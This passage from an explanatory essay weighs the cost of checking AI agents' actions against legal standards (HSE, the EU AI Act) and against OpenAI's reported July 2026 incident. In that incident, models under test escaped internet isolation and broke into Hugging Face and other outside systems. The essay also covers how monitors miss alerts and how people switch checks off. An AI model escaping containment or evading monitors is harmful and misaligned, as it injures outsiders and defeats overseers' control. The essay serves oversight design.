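A critic could still object that the extra money the standard requires would prevent more damage elsewhere. HSE's partial answer is that favouring safety compensates for imprecise estimates. That reasoning applies to agents, because estimates for them are often guesses.

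Lawyers have also questioned how firmly the test rests on precedent. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. Another SHP article reports that Lord Mance criticised the test in his lead judgment in a later case, Baker.

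### As far as technically feasible

The EU AI Act's duty to reduce risk doesn't mention cost. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must eliminate or reduce the risks it identifies "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The provider must add suitable control measures for the risks that remain, and must be able to judge any risk left over acceptable. High-risk systems include tools for screening job applicants, but usually not coding agents that tidy a project.

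These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Read literally, Article 9 could require a check on every action that might harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, whatever the cost. Such checking is clearly feasible, since Anthropic and OpenAI already check large numbers of actions. But adding another checker is always feasible, so a provider can't use feasibility alone to decide when to stop adding them.

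The rest of the article makes the literal reading doubtful. The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" when combining measures. The feasibility wording applies to design and development, but a check on a running agent may count as a control measure, which the provider needs only "where appropriate". A provider could therefore still consider cost when deciding what is reasonable, appropriate or acceptable.

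Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they have defined beforehand. A provider would therefore have to commit to a catch rate before testing its checker, instead of accepting whatever rate the cheapest checker achieved.

### The price of failure at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents harmed outsiders who had no say in how closely anyone checked the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got around their isolation from the internet during internal tests of hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also gained access to a customer of Modal Labs and to a user's account at another service.

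The failure delayed OpenAI's model training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI describes the cost and delay of securing its research systems as "great" but gives no dollar figure.

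OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets the goal of monitoring models' reasoning in all workloads connected to tools. OpenAI had already been monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. By August it required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

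The new monitor is a cascade in which small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger models, which read the agent's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it covers, though the share varies widely between workloads. If an agent's average action costs $0.01, 20% is $0.002, the price of a check in the worked example.

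OpenAI says that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that claim after it knew what to look for. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) casts doubt on whether monitoring an agent's reasoning is an effective defence, citing the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that AI analysis was often wrong or missing key details. An agent's written reasoning may also misrepresent its goals. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replies that the company designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

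A monitor also doesn't help if nobody responds to its alerts. Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. As in Edwards, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go without the precaution.

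### Whether prevention is cheaper than repair

Philip Crosby, a quality manager at the conglomerate ITT, argued in *Quality Is Free* (1979) that preventing defects costs less than dealing with them afterwards. If he was right, companies don't have to choose between low costs and high quality.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of this claim. If monitoring adds 20% to computation, a fixed supply of computers does only 1/1.2, or 83%, of the work it could do without monitoring. Over a year, that loses as much work as leaving the computers idle for almost nine weeks. Judged on computation alone, monitoring would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than four two-week pauses a year.

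This comparison assumes that the monitor covers everything the computers do and that they sit idle during a pause. It leaves out the engineering work after the incident, the longer delay to the largest training run and the damage to outsiders. With those included, the monitor may well be worth running. But a company that counted only its own computing time could reasonably conclude that occasional failures were cheaper than running the monitor.

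Deming's examples are mixed as well, since checking everything could pay for the bank but lost money for the television maker.

Crosby's argument also supports prevention over inspection, and a per-decision check is inspection, because the agent has already chosen a bad action by the time the checker sees it. Prevention would mean training the agent better, giving it clearer instructions or limiting what it can access. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, adding tempting targets outside the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

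In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions for coding agents could cut a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. Instructions take far less computation than a monitor that examines every token. Crosby's argument is therefore a good reason to spend on training, instructions and permissions first, but a weaker reason to check every action.

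### Checks that people switch off

The main practical reply to all these arguments is that a demanding standard can make agents less safe. If a checker is slow or raises many false alarms, people switch it off, as many users of coding agents did with approval prompts. For a checker with catch rate r that people bypass for a share b of their work:

Effective catch rate = r × (1 − b)

Suppose a lenient checker catches 80% of bad actions and people bypass it for 5% of their work, so it stops 76% overall. A strict checker that catches 95% does better only if people bypass it for less than 20% of their work. If they bypass it for 30%, it stops only 66.5% of bad actions. It stops even fewer if people are most likely to bypass it for risky work, where it interrupts them most.

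Companies have reasons to switch off checks too. OpenAI ran the July tests without the classifiers that block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability. It also had a checker called Auto-review, but wasn't using it where these agents worked. In preliminary experiments afterwards, Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run OpenAI tried it on.

British safety guidance allows this reply. According to HSE, an employer should not introduce a precaution if it would still create a greater risk than it prevents once both risks are properly controlled. A check that leads most users to switch to an unprotected mode could fail that test.

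The reply is strongest against checks that interrupt people, and weaker when a check mainly uses computation that someone else pays for. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, so they have no financial reason to avoid it. They may still object to the interruptions. OpenAI warns that extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

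The reply also depends on the user being able to switch the check off. The service that receives the request enforces the narrow permissions that Hagverdiyev tested, so they apply in every mode of the agent. A company can make a few checks compulsory and leave the rest optional. If the compulsory checks rarely interrupt people's work, people have little reason to look for a way around them.

Competition between companies creates a similar problem, because a company that checks less can sell a faster and cheaper agent. HSE disregards an employer's ability to pay because it wants employers to compete on equal terms. A minimum set of checks required of every AI company would likewise remove the advantage of skipping the most important ones.

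### Which actions need a fixed minimum

A compulsory minimum of checking has to cover few enough actions that people will tolerate it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, suggested a way to identify these actions, as part of a design for an AI that derives all its aims from one top-level goal. He argued that rechecking every goal behind a major action would take a trivial amount of computation on fast computer chips. He also claimed that a well-designed AI with such a goal system would never be more than 1% slower than one with a rival design.

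Yudkowsky gave no measurements, and his imagined AI would follow links between its own goals instead of rereading a long transcript. OpenAI's 20% figure suggests that checking today's agents is far from trivial. But Yudkowsky allowed that checks might take a lot of computation, and proposed approximations that use computation where it matters most.

In his proposal, the AI uses quick rules of thumb to form a plan, then runs one thorough check on the finished plan. This takes much less computation than checking every alternative it considered. In the thorough check, the AI first assesses whether the action could have large, irreversible consequences. Dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, and a simple measure, such as how much matter an action affects, can be enough to tell them apart. If the AI wrongly classes the action as minor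 at this first step, it won't use enough computation to notice even obvious harm.

A builder can turn that first step into a test that leaves out cost. An action needs a fixed minimum of checking if its worst foreseeable outcome meets both of these conditions:

1. Nobody can undo it before it does serious harm.
2. It would ruin the operator, or fall on people who haven't agreed to the risk.

| Action | Can someone undo it in time? | Who bears the worst outcome? | Fixed minimum? |
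|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an ordinary project file under version control | Yes | The operator | No |
| Deleting the operator's own old test results | No | The operator, who can afford it | No |
| Deleting shared branches that have a backup | Yes | Colleagues | No |
| Deleting a shared database that has no backup | No | Colleagues and customers | Yes |
| Sending customer records to an outside address | No | Customers | Yes |
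| Editing a file that makes another program shut down servers | No | Customers | Yes |

At a minimum, something other than the agent should check the action before it happens and be able to block it, and the builder should have tested that check on bad actions of the same kind. A rule in code is enough where it can express the limit, such as a list of approved recipients. A person's approval shouldn't count by itself, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. OpenAI's monitor wouldn't count either when it reviews actions afterward, because an alert can take 30 minutes to arrive and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond. If the builder can't provide such a check, the agent shouldn't have permission to take the action.

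The test doesn't use the probability of a bad action, which is the number builders find hardest to measure. Switching to a more reliable model therefore doesn't remove an action from the list, but making a backup or narrowing the agent's permissions can. The word "foreseeable" excludes disasters that nobody can connect to anything the agent can do.

Builders must also apply the test to groups of actions. Yudkowsky warned that an AI might clear its whole memory through a million small decisions, each too minor to trigger a check, and suggested random sampling as one way to catch this. For payments or deletions, a running total works better, because the checker can require the minimum once the total passes a set limit.

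The minimum can be cheap. If 20 actions in a run of 1,000 qualify and each check costs 20 cents, the minimum adds $4, compared with $200 for checking all of them. Operators can then use the break-even formula to decide whether to check the other 980, and whether to check the 20 more thoroughly than the minimum requires.
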